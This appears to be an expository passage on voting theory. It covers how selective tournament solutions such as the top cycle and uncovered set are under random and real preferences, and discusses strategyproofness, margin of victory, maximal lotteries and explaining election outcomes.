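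Even when voters' rankings are completely random, half of all elections with ten alternatives have a Condorcet winner, and all but the crudest rules in this family select only that alternative. Theorems that assume each pairwise contest is decided by a fair coin toss do not reflect this, because under that assumption there is almost never a Condorcet winner once there are twenty alternatives.

### The top cycle still includes everything

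Bell (1981) proved in *A Random Voting Graph Almost Surely has a Hamiltonian Cycle* that under impartial culture with many voters, the probability that the top cycle contains every alternative tends to 1 as n grows. The Hamiltonian cycle in the title is Camion's cycle of wins through all the alternatives.

The threshold theorem for independent pairs doesn't cover this result. The pairs are independent once the strengths are fixed, but some of the win probabilities are too small. The strongest of n alternatives has a strength near √(2 log n) and the weakest near −√(2 log n), so the weakest beats the strongest with probability of order n^(−4), ignoring logarithmic factors, far below the 1/n that the theorem requires. The top cycle still contains all the alternatives because the strongest one has close competitors. With a thousand alternatives, it loses to about 11 of the other 999, nearly all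 of them strong. These in turn lose to slightly weaker alternatives, and a long enough chain of wins leads from the weakest alternative to the strongest.

Bell's theorem concerns large electorates. The opposite case, with few voters and many alternatives, arises when a handful of search engines rank web pages or a fixed panel of people compares a large pool of outputs from a language model. Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, showed that for every fixed odd number of voters from three upward, the top cycle (also called the Smith set) again includes every alternative with high probability. The probability of an exception falls slowly as the number of alternatives grows.

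To see how slowly, suppose there are three voters. Give each alternative three independent scores between 0 and 1, one from each voter, and let each voter rank the alternatives from the lowest score up. A random rival beats an alternative with scores x, y and z if at least two voters give the rival a lower score. When x, y and z are small, this has probability about

xy + yz + xz.

To have a reasonable chance of beating all n rivals, an alternative needs this sum to be about 1/n, which typically means a score of order 1/√n from each voter. The probability that a given alternative gets such scores from all three voters is of order n^(−3/2). Since there are n alternatives, the probability that one of them is a Condorcet winner is of order 1/√n.

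With three voters and n alternatives, the probability of a Condorcet winner is about 2.8/√n, or 9 percent for a thousand alternatives. By symmetry, a Condorcet loser is equally likely, so the top cycle at that size excludes at least one alternative in about one election in six. If a fair coin decides each pairwise comparison instead, the chance of an exclusion is below one in 10,000 with only twenty alternatives.

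With five voters, the chance of an exclusion falls in proportion to n^(−2/3), and the exponent approaches −1 as the number of voters rises. Berchenko and Liu also show that the top cycle hardly ever has an intermediate size. With three voters, the probability that it has exactly three members is of order n^(−3/2), and the chance that it contains a fixed fraction of the alternatives, such as a third, falls exponentially. Random rankings make a single winner much more likely than coin flips do, but the top cycle remains close to an all-or-nothing rule.

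### Fey's conjecture and small electorates

Fey conjectured that the results for the uncovered set and the Banks set also carry over from fair coins to random rankings. No published proof or refutation seems to exist, but the conjecture is false for small and very large electorates.

When voters are few, unanimity is enough to refute it. The uncovered set never contains an alternative that every voter ranks below the same other alternative, and such alternatives are common on a long list. With two voters, the alternative in position j on one ballot avoids this fate only if the other voter ranks it above all j − 1 alternatives ahead of it. This has probability 1/j. The expected number that survive is therefore

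1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

or about 7.5 for a thousand alternatives.

A similar count shows that when three voters rank a thousand alternatives at random, the uncovered set contains at most about 29 of them on average, and with five voters at most about 157. With three voters, the top cycle contains all thousand in roughly five elections out of six. For any fixed number of voters, the expected size of the uncovered set grows no faster than a power of log n, so the share of alternatives in it tends to zero. The Banks set and the minimal covering set are subsets of the uncovered set, so they are at least as selective.

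Scott and Fey's proof for the minimal covering set also depends on a property that small electorates lack. In large coin-flip tournaments, the smallest dominating set (a group such that every outsider loses to at least one member) grows with the number of alternatives. With three voters, some set of three alternatives is always enough, no matter how many alternatives there are. With 2k − 1 voters, the size needed in the worst case grows in proportion to k log k, regardless of the number of alternatives. Ai and Yi (2026) proved this growth rate in *The maximum domination number of k-majority tournaments*, settling a question open since 2006.

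### Fey's conjecture and large electorates

With many voters, unanimity is too rare to exclude much, but in the normal model differences in strength exclude alternatives instead. Let x be the weakest of n alternatives and y the strongest, with strengths −s and s, where s is close to √(2 log n). To be in the uncovered set, x must beat y or beat some z that beats y. It almost certainly doesn't beat y, so it needs such a z.

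A very weak z may lose to x but will hardly ever beat y, and a very strong z has the opposite problem. The best candidate is halfway between them, at strength 0, because the logarithm of Φ is a concave function. There, x beats z with probability Φ(−s), and z beats y with the same probability. But the strongest of n normal variables lies about where the chance of exceeding it is 1/n, so Φ(−s) is itself about 1/n. Given the strengths, the two contests are independent. The expected number of two-step routes from x to y is therefore at most about

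n · (1/n) · (1/n) = 1/n.

By the first-moment method, the chance that any such route exists tends to zero. Without one, the strongest alternative covers the weakest, so the uncovered set excludes at least one alternative with high probability. The conjecture therefore fails in Bell's setting, where the electorate grows without limit before the list of alternatives does. With a thousand alternatives, for example, the weakest beats about 11 others and the strongest loses to about 11. Those that lose to the weakest are nearly all weak themselves, and those that beat the strongest are nearly all strong, so the two groups almost never overlap.

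As n grows, the share of alternatives that are excluded approaches zero. The number of routes from an average alternative to the strongest grows roughly in proportion to the cube root of n. The same kind of estimate for weaker alternatives suggests that the excluded share shrinks about as fast as n^(−0.13). The uncovered set then contains nearly every alternative but almost never all of them, which is the distinction behind Fey's warning about the order of the quantifiers.

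But an exponent of −0.13 is so small that the limit is a poor guide to any list a group might vote on. An average alternative has about 0.3 two-step routes to the strongest with 30 alternatives, 0.7 with a thousand, and 5 with a million. Even with a thousand alternatives, therefore, an average one has nearly an even chance of being covered by the strongest.

Under impartial culture, most alternatives' strengths cluster in the middle and a few lie far from it, so an average alternative's chance of beating the strongest shrinks to about 1/n. In Saile and Suksompong's gap model, by contrast, the strengths are evenly spaced, and the uncovered set includes every alternative once n is large.

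Saile and Suksompong's theorem about noisy voters, who judge each pair independently, has a counterpart for the top cycle. With a fixed odd number k of voters, the top cycle includes everything with high probability if each voter's chance of preferring either alternative in a pair shrinks more slowly than

n^(−2/(k+1)).

Ignoring constants, this expression is 0.03 for a thousand alternatives and three voters, and 0.1 with five voters. With 51 voters, it stays above 1/2 until there are about 67 million alternatives, and the chance of preferring the weaker alternative cannot be above 1/2. The theorem for the uncovered set needs even more alternatives. For an electorate of ordinary size, neither theorem guarantees that a rule keeps every alternative.

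### Simulated elections

Brandt and Seedig tested the rules on lists of realistic length. Seedig describes the experiments, which used 51 voters, between 5 and 30 alternatives, and 100 runs for each setting. They compared eight models:

- Fair coins decide every pair.
- In a noise model, each voter judges each pair separately and picks the better alternative with probability 0.55.
- Under impartial culture, all rankings are equally likely.
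- Impartial anonymous culture treats all ways of distributing the voters among the rankings as equally likely, regardless of which voter holds which ranking.
- An urn model starts with one ball per ranking. After each voter draws, the ball goes back with ten copies of itself, so later voters may imitate earlier ones.
- The Mallows model has a reference ranking. Each pair on which a voter's ranking disagrees with it multiplies that ranking's probability by 0.95.
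- A mixture of four Mallows models, with a factor of 0.9, represents an electorate with four schools of thought.
- In a spatial model, voters and alternatives are random points in a square, and voters prefer alternatives that are closer to them.

In the last six models, each voter has a consistent ranking. For all reasonable settings of these models with ten or more alternatives, every rule except the top cycle excluded at least 75 percent of the alternatives on average. The top cycle was nearly as unselective as the rule that picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and all the alternatives otherwise.

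Part of the 75 percent comes from elections with a Condorcet winner, in which all the rules exclude every other alternative. Under impartial culture with ten alternatives, about half of elections have one. The crude rule keeps only the Condorcet winner in those elections and all ten alternatives in the rest, for an average of 5.4. The uncovered set kept at most 2.5 on average, which means at most about four in elections without a Condorcet winner. It is therefore selective in those elections too, as the shortage of two-step routes would suggest.

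Seedig sorts the rules into five groups by selectivity, from least to most selective:

1. the top cycle
2. the uncovered set and the Banks set
3. the iterated uncovered set, the minimal covering set and the tournament equilibrium set
4. the bipartisan set
5. the Slater, Copeland and Markov sets

The Markov set nearly always had a single member. The iterated uncovered set and the minimal covering set were smaller on average than the Banks set, although neither always lies inside it. The iterated uncovered set was also clearly smaller than the uncovered set, so repeating the rule excludes more alternatives here, unlike in large coin-flip tournaments.

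However, the rules other than the top cycle differed much less from one another than the results for fair coins suggest. Seedig concludes that selectivity is a poor basis for choosing among them and that the choice should depend on which axioms they satisfy.

In the noise model, majority voting amplifies a small individual tendency to be right. If each of 51 voters is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 76 percent of the time. The noise model is then the Condorcet random model with an upset probability of about 0.24. The bipartisan set kept a fairly steady share of the alternatives from run to run, as it did with fair coins, but the share was smaller in the noise model.

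Seedig found that impartial culture, the urn models and the Mallows mixtures gave similar distributions of sizes. The agreement of the urn models adds little evidence, because with ten alternatives they are almost the same as impartial culture. There are then 3.6 million rankings, so adding ten balls per draw gives only about a 0.4 percent chance that any of the 51 voters draws a copied ball. With five alternatives there are only 120 rankings, and the ten extra balls have a large effect. A real test of imitation among voters would need the number of copies to grow with the number of rankings.

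Seedig acknowledges a different weakness in the Mallows model: it favors majority relations without cycles, which often leave little for a tournament solution to decide. Mixtures were included for this reason.

### Rankings that still produce large winner sets

Consistent rankings alone don't make the rules selective. Suppose each voter chooses at random among the n rotations of a fixed order of n alternatives, where n is odd. For n = 5, the rotations are abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd. Every rotation except bcdea ranks a above b, so about 80 percent of a large electorate prefers a to b. By the same reasoning, about 80 percent prefer b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

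In a large electorate, each alternative almost certainly beats the (n − 1)/2 alternatives that follow it in the circle and loses to the rest. All the alternatives are then interchangeable, so every tournament solution, including the Copeland set, must select all of them. This holds even when the majorities are lopsided, because tournament solutions do not depend on margins.

Impartial culture is therefore not the worst case. Gehrlein claimed that it minimizes the chance of a Condorcet winner, but *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* refutes this with a distribution of rankings under which one is much rarer. The simulations covered no electorate of this kind, only ones whose preferences were either unstructured or centered on a few common views. How selective a rule is in practice depends on whether actual voters' preferences are more like those in the simulations or the rotations.

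### Voting over points in space

Political scientists often assume that preferences have structure. In the simplest model, all the alternatives lie on one line, such as from left to right, and each voter prefers alternatives closer to an ideal position. The voters' rankings are then single-peaked, and Black showed that such rankings cannot produce majority cycles. With an odd number of voters, there is always a Condorcet winner, so every rule that selects a Condorcet winner when one exists gives the same result.

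Feld and Grofman, in *Partial single peakedness*, stress that single-peakedness is a strong assumption. For a given order of n alternatives along a line, only 2^(n−1) of the n! possible rankings are single-peaked, which is 67 percent for three alternatives, 13 percent for five and 1 percent for seven. They add that practically no political situation has voters whose preferences are all single-peaked.

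With two or more dimensions, the guarantee disappears. Suppose the ideal points of three voters form an equilateral triangle, and the current policy is at its center. Reflecting the policy across one side leaves the two voters at the ends of that side exactly as far from it as before. A point very slightly closer to both of them therefore wins by two votes to one. Repeating this with the second and third sides moves the policy to a point about 5.3 times as far from the center as each side is. All three voters now prefer the original policy, although a majority approved every step.

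McKelvey proved in 1976 that a sequence of majority votes can lead from almost any point in a spatial model to almost any other, so the top cycle is almost always the entire space. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to more general preferences.

These theorems concern paths of any length, though they gained a reputation for showing that majority rule is chaotic. In 1986, McKelvey showed that the uncovered set is not the whole space, and unanimity again gives part of the reason. Any point outside the triangle is farther from all three voters than the nearest point on the triangle is, so all three prefer the nearest point. The uncovered set respects unanimity, as *Split Cycle* (2020) also states, and therefore excludes the outside point. For any number of voters, the uncovered set lies within the smallest convex region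 that contains all their ideal points, while the top cycle is not confined to that region.

Fey also cites simulations by De Donder in which the uncovered set and the bipartisan set gave sharp predictions for spatial preferences. These results are consistent with the theorem for fair coins, because spatial voting can produce only a small fraction of all tournaments. With 100 alternatives and 51 voters in a plane, 302 coordinates determine all 4,950 contests, whereas the theorem assumes that a separate coin flip decides each contest.

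In Seedig's spatial simulations, the winner sets were very small, even though McKelvey's theorem applies to two dimensions. McKelvey's paths may use any point in the plane, including points an agenda setter would choose for the purpose, whereas the simulated elections offered at most 30 random points. The simulated voters were also spread evenly over a square. This made the electorate nearly symmetric about the center, so the point closest to the center usually beat the others. Cycles require several points that are almost equally central. A committee that chooses from a fixed list of proposals resembles the simulation, while a legislature in which anyone may draft another amendment is closer to McKelvey's setting.

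### Real ballots

PrefLib, a public library of preference data, contains rankings of films, sushi, election candidates and Formula 1 drivers. When Seedig examined it in 2014, it held 354 data sets in which a strict majority preferred one alternative in every pair. Of these, 345 (97 percent) had a Condorcet winner. In the other nine, the uncovered set never had more than four members, although the largest of the nine had 242 alternatives. In a tournament of that size decided by coin flips, the uncovered set almost certainly contains all 242.

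Bachmeier and colleagues found that most of the 354 majority relations contain no cycle, so they rank all the alternatives from first to last, and a tournament solution simply selects the top one. Fifty-eight others contain cycles, but three voters could have produced each of them. The last two have 240 and 242 alternatives. Five voters could have produced the smaller one, and the computation for the larger one did not finish within a day. The actual electorates ranged from 4 to 44,000 voters.

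Under impartial culture, the majority relation rarely gives a full ranking when there are many alternatives. *Gaussian Bounds for Noise Correlation of Functions* shows that, with n alternatives, the probability of a full ranking falls like e raised to a negative multiple of n^(5/3), much faster than the probability of a Condorcet winner. A majority relation without cycles on a long list would therefore be strong evidence that voters share some common view of the alternatives.

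Most real elections, however, have only a few candidates, which makes a Condorcet winner likely even when rankings are random. With three alternatives and a large electorate, random rankings produce one 91 percent of the time. If all 354 PrefLib data sets were of this kind, about 31 would be expected to lack a Condorcet winner. If each had only three voters, who produce cycles less often, the number would be about 20. Only nine of the actual data sets lack one, and allowing for more than three alternatives would raise the expected number. So real preferences in this collection are more orderly than under impartial culture, and the small number of candidates doesn't account for all of the difference.

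The count has other limits. It omits 185 data sets, about a third of the total at the time, in which at least one pair was tied. It gives a poll about sushi the same weight as a political election. Contributors also chose what the library contains, rather than sampling elections at random.

The larger gap in the evidence is for long lists of alternatives. The theorems that make the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set look useless are about tournaments with dozens or hundreds of alternatives, and few real electorates rank that many. In one case where they did, the PrefLib tournament with 242 alternatives, the uncovered set was tiny. A single example can't establish a rule, but this one agrees with the simulations and with the calculation for random rankings, and its uncovered set is far smaller than fair coin flips would produce.

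## Choosing a voting rule and narrowing a large winner set

A committee usually has to choose one option. If its voting rule returns several, a further step, such as a random draw or a decision by the chair, must pick one of them. When the rule narrows a thousand alternatives to three, the votes have settled most of the question. When it returns all thousand, a random draw ignores the ballots, and a chair who picks freely has the power of a dictator. Anyone designing a voting procedure therefore needs to know what a large winner set is good for and what is lost by shrinking it.

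### What a large winner set protects against

In the six-alternative example, the Copeland rule elects b, which is the last choice of the voter with the ranking deacfb. If this voter moves a to the top and reports adecfb instead, a now beats d and e by three votes to two and becomes the Condorcet winner. The Copeland rule then elects a, which the voter prefers to b, so the voter benefits from misreporting.

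Under the top cycle, the same lie changes the winner set from {a, b, c, d, e} to {a}. The voter gets rid of b and c but also loses d and e, which the voter prefers to a. Whether the lie helps depends on which of the five alternatives the tie-break would have picked.

Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, make this precise with a criterion that goes back to Fishburn. A voter prefers the set X to the set Y if two conditions hold:

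- The voter prefers everything that is only in X to everything in Y.
- The voter prefers everything in X to everything that is only in Y.

One justification is that a chair will choose from the set using a ranking that the voters don't know. Whatever that ranking is, the choice from X is then at least as good for the voter as the choice from Y. A rule is strategyproof in this sense if no voter can get a set they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

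The top cycle is strategyproof. The argument is simplest when a voter's lie shrinks it from Y to a smaller set X inside Y. The voter gains only if they prefer every member of X to every alternative that dropped out. Their honest ballot then already supports X against the dropped alternatives. Since X beats those alternatives after the lie, it also beat them before. X also beat everything outside Y before the lie, because all of Y did. X was therefore already a dominant set, so the top cycle could not have been as large as Y.

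Brandt and Lederer prove that very few other rules have this property. Their theorem covers all rules that depend only on the majority margins, including every tournament solution and methods like the Borda count. It assumes three mild conditions: the rule treats all alternatives alike, every alternative is the sole winner in some election, and copying the whole electorate doesn't change the result. A strategyproof rule that meets these conditions must always select a dominant set. It must also be robust, meaning that if the set it selects in one election is dominant in a second, it selects only alternatives from that set in the second election.

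Since the top cycle is the smallest dominant set, no rule of this kind is more selective. A second theorem shows that the top cycle is the only such rule if every set of alternatives must also be the winner set in some election. This theorem applies only when majority ties are allowed, because without ties the top cycle never has exactly two members. The first theorem holds even without ties if there are at least five alternatives. With four or fewer, the uncovered set is also strategyproof.

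The designer therefore faces a tradeoff between narrowing the winner set and preventing manipulation. In almost all large tournaments decided by fair coins, the top cycle includes every alternative. Any rule within the theorem's scope that excludes even one member of the top cycle can be manipulated in some election. The theorem doesn't establish how often such elections occur or whether voters would recognize them. In the example, the voter had to know that a was one vote short against both d and e.

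Kelly's weaker definition of strategyproofness allows more selective rules. Under this definition, a lie succeeds only if the voter finds every member of the new winner set at least as good as every member of the old one. *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer, 2021) reports that the uncovered set satisfies this definition when voters rank the alternatives without ties. The bipartisan set also satisfies it, because it is stable and monotonic.

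Either kind of protection requires an unpredictable tie-break. If the deacfb voter knows that the chair would pick b from the five members of the top cycle, the voter can lie to make a win instead. A rule combined with a known tie-break always produces a single winner. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, when at least three alternatives can win, every such procedure is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation.

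### Counting the results that would have to change

A committee can narrow any winner set by keeping only the alternatives with the largest margin of victory. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2020) defines a winner's margin as the smallest number of pairwise results that must be reversed to remove it from the winner set. For an excluded alternative, the margin is the negative of the smallest number of reversals needed to bring it in.

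In the six-alternative example, b has a margin of victory of 2 for the top cycle. It can reach every other alternative by at least two paths that share no contest, such as the paths to a through d and through e. If one contest is reversed, b can still reach all of them. Two reversals can remove b from the top cycle, because a would be a Condorcet winner if it also beat d and e. The other four members have a margin of only 1, since reversing a's win over b makes b a Condorcet winner. Choosing the members with the largest margin therefore narrows the top cycle from five alternatives to b.

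Comparing margins doesn't narrow the uncovered set {a, b, d} in this example, because all three winners have a margin of 1. Reversing b's win over c removes b, because c then covers it, and reversing a's win over b removes both a and d. Margins also can't separate alternatives that tie for the most wins in the Copeland set, because one reversal is enough to remove any of them.

For the top cycle, counting wins is a simpler way to get much the same ranking as the margin of victory. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* proves that an alternative with more wins never has a smaller margin than one with fewer, and that alternatives with equally many wins have equal margins. Ranking by margin is therefore the same as ranking by wins, except that it may tie alternatives with different numbers of wins.

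In almost all tournaments decided by fair coin flips, the way to remove x from the top cycle with the fewest reversals is either to reverse all of x's wins or to make the rival with the fewest losses a Condorcet winner. The margin of x is therefore the smaller of x's number of wins and that rival's number of losses. If a single alternative has the most wins, its number of losses limits every other alternative's margin but not its own, so it alone has the largest margin. If two or more share the lead, the same limit applies to nearly all alternatives, and most of them tie for the largest margin.

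*Margin of Victory in Tournaments* found this all-or-nothing pattern in other models too. Its experiments used six random models, including fair coins and random rankings, with 5 to 30 alternatives and 100 tournaments per setting. For the top cycle, a single alternative had the largest margin in about 73 percent of tournaments, and in the rest many alternatives usually shared it. The 73 percent includes tournaments with a Condorcet winner, where the top cycle already had only one member. When the top cycle had more than ten members, on average a third of them shared the largest margin.

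Narrowing worked better for the uncovered set. Keeping only the alternatives with the largest margin left about two on average under fair coins and in the noise models, and about 1.4 when voters had consistent rankings. Neither number grew with the number of alternatives. The narrowed uncovered set is therefore almost as selective as the Copeland set, and its choice does not depend on wins alone.

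When a thousand alternatives are evenly matched, their places in the uncovered set are typically secure. An alternative x beats about 500 others, and about half of those beat any given rival y, so x has about 250 two-step routes to y. No two of these routes share a contest, so excluding x would require reversing at least one contest in every route to some rival. X typically has more than 200 routes even to the rival that is hardest for it to reach. The large winner set therefore doesn't depend on a few close contests. But the alternative with the largest margin, like the Copeland winner, owes its lead mostly to luck.

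Getting into the uncovered set is much easier than getting out of it. Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong show in *Margin of Victory for Tournament Solutions* that an excluded alternative can get in with at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ reversed results, or ten for a thousand alternatives, because it only has to beat the members of a small dominating set. In the example, f loses every contest, but two reversals are enough, because if f beat a and b, it could reach c, d and e through b. Under the Copeland rule, an alternative may need as many as n − 2 reversals. The number of reversals matters if someone can bribe players or voters, because it is the number of results they have to buy.

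Computing the winners' margins takes polynomial time for the top cycle and the uncovered set but is NP-hard for the Banks set. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* suggests treating the narrowed uncovered set as a rule of its own, but leaves a full study of its axioms to later work. The narrowed rule can exclude members of the top cycle, so Brandt and Lederer's theorem implies that it is not strategyproof.

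### Using the size of the majorities

Tournament solutions ignore the size of majorities, but most elections produce vote totals anyway, and these can break many ties. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (Holliday, 2025) studies a rule meant to be easy to explain to voters. The rule elects the candidate with the most pairwise wins. If several candidates tie, it elects the one among them with the smallest single loss, measured by the margin of votes.

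The rule is intended for a general election with four or five finalists. Four finalists have six contests, so they can't all lose twice. Anyone with the most wins therefore has at most one loss, and the tie-break compares a single number for each of them.

Suppose a, b, c and d from the six-alternative example are the finalists. Alternatives a and b have two wins each. Each also has one loss by a single vote, b to a and a to d, so comparing the sizes of their losses leaves them tied. With five voters, a margin can only be 1, 3 or 5, so equal margins are common. With 100,001 voters, b might lose to a by 1,201 votes while a loses to d by 3,105, and b would then win. Even if that many voters ranked the finalists at random, which keeps the margins close to zero, two given contests would have equal margins in fewer than one election in 200.

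Five finalists may each win two contests and lose two. In Holliday's example, A loses by 6 votes and by 2, B loses twice by 4, and everyone else loses by more. The rule elects A because reversing the 2-vote loss would give A more wins than anyone else. An earlier version compared worst losses and would have elected B. Holliday prefers the new version partly because voters may find "the candidate whose worst loss is smallest" confusing.

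For up to four finalists, Holliday proves that five axioms lead to this rule whenever no two contests have the same margin:

- If A could become a Condorcet winner by gaining some number of votes in one contest, and B could not do so even by gaining that number in every contest, then B is not the sole winner.
- Changing a contest that involves neither A nor B can't change the winner from A to B.
- A winner still wins if one of its victories grows by as many votes as a rival's victory over someone else.
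- B can't win if A beats B and also beats everyone B beats by at least as much as B does.
- If all margins differ, there is only one winner.

Holliday considers the fourth axiom the least compelling, because it ignores how narrowly B lost. It is also the axiom that excludes Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst loss is smallest. Minimax breaks ties just as well but can elect a Condorcet loser. The plain Copeland rule violates only the last axiom.

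For five finalists, the proof changes the first axiom to be about having the most wins instead of being a Condorcet winner. It also adds an axiom called immunity to spoilers, under which adding a candidate whom the winner beats can't make a third candidate win. Holliday leaves elections with six or more finalists to future work.

Immunity to spoilers does not protect against near-copies of a candidate. Suppose d wins the cycle of a, b and d because its loss is the smallest. Adding c, the slightly weaker copy of b from the Copeland example, gives a and b two wins each and leaves d with one, so d can no longer win. The axiom doesn't apply here because d loses to c. A party may therefore still gain from getting two similar candidates into the final.

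The choice of tie-break will seldom matter in ordinary political elections. Of more than 300 American ranked-ballot elections in one collection, Holliday knows of only two without a Condorcet winner. Using margins can't restore strategyproofness, because Brandt and Lederer's theorem implies that every strategyproof rule within its scope ignores the size of the majorities.

### Drawing the winner by lot

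A random draw can give some winners a higher probability than others. Maximal lotteries, which Kreweras introduced in 1965, assign probabilities to the alternatives using the majority margins. For any fixed alternative x, at least as many voters, on average over the draw, prefer the lottery's outcome to x as prefer x to the outcome. The probabilities are an optimal strategy in the game that defines the bipartisan set, except that a player scores the majority margin instead of 1 or −1.

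In the six-alternative example, a beats b by one vote, b beats d by three, and d beats a by one. The maximal lottery assigns probability 3/5 to a and 1/5 each to b and d. Against this lottery, b loses by one vote with probability 3/5 and wins by three with probability 1/5, so its average margin is zero. The average is also zero for a and d, and negative for c, e and f. The three-voter electorate with the same tournament decides every contest by one vote, so its maximal lottery assigns probability 1/3 each to a, b and d.

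The lottery thus favors a, although b has the most wins and the other methods that narrowed the winner set to one alternative chose b. This is because b has a large majority over d. If the lottery gave d more weight, b would score well against the lottery, so most of the weight has to go to a, the only alternative that beats b.

With an odd number of voters, every margin is odd, so the parity argument for the bipartisan set still works: the maximal lottery is unique and gives positive probability to an odd number of alternatives. Brandl's theorem on random games also applies to margins of any size if they meet its reversal condition, and then, on average, half of the alternatives have positive probability. A lottery over about 500 of a thousand alternatives selects a single winner, but the choice is hardly less arbitrary than a draw from the full list.

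Random rankings don't meet Brandl's condition, and they often produce a Condorcet winner, which the lottery selects with certainty. With three alternatives and a large electorate, the lottery therefore gives positive probability to only about 1.18 alternatives on average, compared with 1.5 under Brandl's condition. With ten alternatives, it selects a single alternative with certainty in about half of elections. There seems to be no exact formula for the rest. In the PrefLib data, nearly every data set without ties had a Condorcet winner, so chance would rarely have affected the outcome.

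Unlike the count of wins, maximal lotteries are not sensitive to near-copies. If several alternatives have the same margins against everyone else, they share the probability that one of them would have had alone. However, the result can be hard to defend after the draw. In the example, d wins one time in five, although four of the five voters prefer b to d. A second draw from the same ballots might also produce a different winner.

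### Limiting the field first

All these problems are smaller when there are few alternatives. If a fair coin decides each pairwise comparison, half of tournaments on four alternatives have a Condorcet winner, as do 31 percent of those on five. If many voters rank the alternatives at random, the figures are 82 and 75 percent. An organization can therefore use a preliminary round to choose a few finalists and compare only those in pairs. Alaska has held general elections among four finalists chosen in an earlier vote, though it counted the ballots by instant-runoff voting instead of pairwise comparisons.

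The preliminary round may eliminate the alternative that would have won. Suppose four candidates are each the first choice of 24 percent of the voters, and the remaining 4 percent favor a compromise candidate whom everyone else ranks second. The compromise candidate is a Condorcet winner, beating each of the others by 76 percent to 24, but finishes last in a vote on first choices and would miss a final among the top four.

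Counting pairwise wins in the preliminary round would prevent this, but it requires all the comparisons the organization wanted to avoid. If a thousand alternatives are nearly equal, luck will also decide most of the places in the final. Whoever controls the list gains power over the result, much like an agenda setter.

Brandt and Lederer describe a filter that shortens the list of winners without losing strategyproofness. It first removes every alternative that all voters rank below some other alternative, and then takes the top cycle of the rest. With the rankings abcd, bcda and cdab, it removes d and leaves the cycle of a, b and c. Reversing the two steps would make the filter open to manipulation. The filter can be more selective than the top cycle because it uses information that the majority margins don't contain.

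How many alternatives the first step filters out depends on the number of voters. If three voters rank a thousand alternatives at random, it removes nearly all of them. In a large electorate, unanimity is rare, so it removes very few.

### Explaining a win or a loss

A committee also has to justify its choice to the people who wanted something else. Publishing all the pairwise results lets anyone check the outcome, but a thousand alternatives produce 499,500 results. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025), in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, look for the smallest set of results that guarantees an alternative's place among the winners, however the other contests turn out. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026), in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, do the same for losers. The next table applies both ideas to the six-alternative example, which has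 fifteen results.

| Statement | Results that are enough to prove it |
|---|---|
| a is in the uncovered set | a beats b, c and f; b beats d and e |
| b is in the Copeland set | b beats c, d, e and f; d beats a |
| c is not in the uncovered set | b beats c, d, e and f; a beats c |
| e is not in the Copeland set | b, c and d beat e |
| f is not in the top cycle | a, b, c, d and e beat f |

The first row shows that, for every other alternative, a either beats it or beats something that does. A committee could explain that d does not cover a because a beats b and b beats d, and likewise for each of the others. The fourth row needs only three results. They leave e with at most two wins, and since the average is 2.5, some other alternative must have at least three.

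For the top cycle and the uncovered set, one can always prove that an alternative is a winner with n − 1 results, which form a tree leading from the winner to all the others. Proving that an alternative is a Copeland winner, meaning that it has the most wins, usually takes far more. Unless it is a Condorcet winner, the proof needs n − 1 times as many results as the alternative has losses, because it must show that every rival has at least that many losses. With a thousand evenly matched alternatives, a typical Copeland winner has 551 wins and 448 losses. The smallest proof then contains about 448,000 results, or 90 percent of the tournament, compared with 999 results for the uncovered set.

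It is often easier to explain why an alternative lost than why it won. With n alternatives, at most n pairwise results are needed to show that one is not in the Copeland set, and n − 1 are enough for the uncovered set. Showing that an alternative is not in the top cycle can take about n²/4 results, because the proof must include every contest between a dominant set and the alternatives outside it.

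The 2026 paper focuses on losers because people who dislike a decision need an explanation the most. It cites research in which explanations made voters more satisfied with election outcomes, especially voters whose favorites had lost. Neither paper tests its own explanations on voters, but both call for such studies.

A short proof also doesn't show that an alternative is strong. Contet and colleagues point out that for the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Copeland set, the smallest proof has the same size for every winner, so proof size can't help to choose among them. If a draw picks b from the uncovered set {a, b, d}, five results prove that b belongs there, but five others prove the same about a, so the only reason to give a's supporters for choosing b is that it won the draw.
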